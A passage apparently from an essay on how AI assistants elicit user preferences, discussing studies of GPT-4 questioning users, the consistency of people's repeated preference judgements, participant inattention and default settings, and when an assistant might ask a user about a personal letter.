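Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. On average, participants whom GPT-4 had questioned gave much the same answers to the test cases as those who had only written a description. But the study compared group averages, which would have stayed the same if questioning had moved some people towards "yes" and equally many towards "no".

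### How much judging people will do

Even if choosing is good for people, they do it unevenly. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. If all were reversals, and each choice matched a settled preference with probability q, then

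q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

which gives q = 0.8. Even a perfect model of these people would then predict only four choices in five. With 75 comparisons from ten people, this is a rough estimate.

Participants are also sometimes inattentive, even when they are paid. In the memory study, researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other irregularities. In the lottery experiment, participants' winnings depended on their instructions to the agent, but six of the 296 who finished wrote nothing informative (one wrote only "select A"). Ellis and Huang excluded another 23 who had pasted text into the box. Unpaid users will probably put in less effort.

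It is harder to establish whether people change default settings. The Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, a small share for one of eight options, but that figure doesn't measure how many people kept the default or changed something else. If most people keep the default, a right to set their own limits will matter less in practice than the limits a company sets in advance.

These findings count against a system that works only while its user keeps judging, but not against asking occasionally. The lottery experiment suggests that a couple of well-chosen decisions can be as useful as a page of instructions. The harder problem is choosing what to ask about. The value-of-information rule treats the user's thinking only as a burden, which is reasonable for a seat on a train. For the letter to Ruth's neighbour, the thinking may be worth more to her than the time it takes, so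 the assistant should ask even if it is fairly sure of the answer. It should also word the question carefully, because "Do you want to make peace?" and "Do you want to let this go unanswered?" could lead her to different letters.
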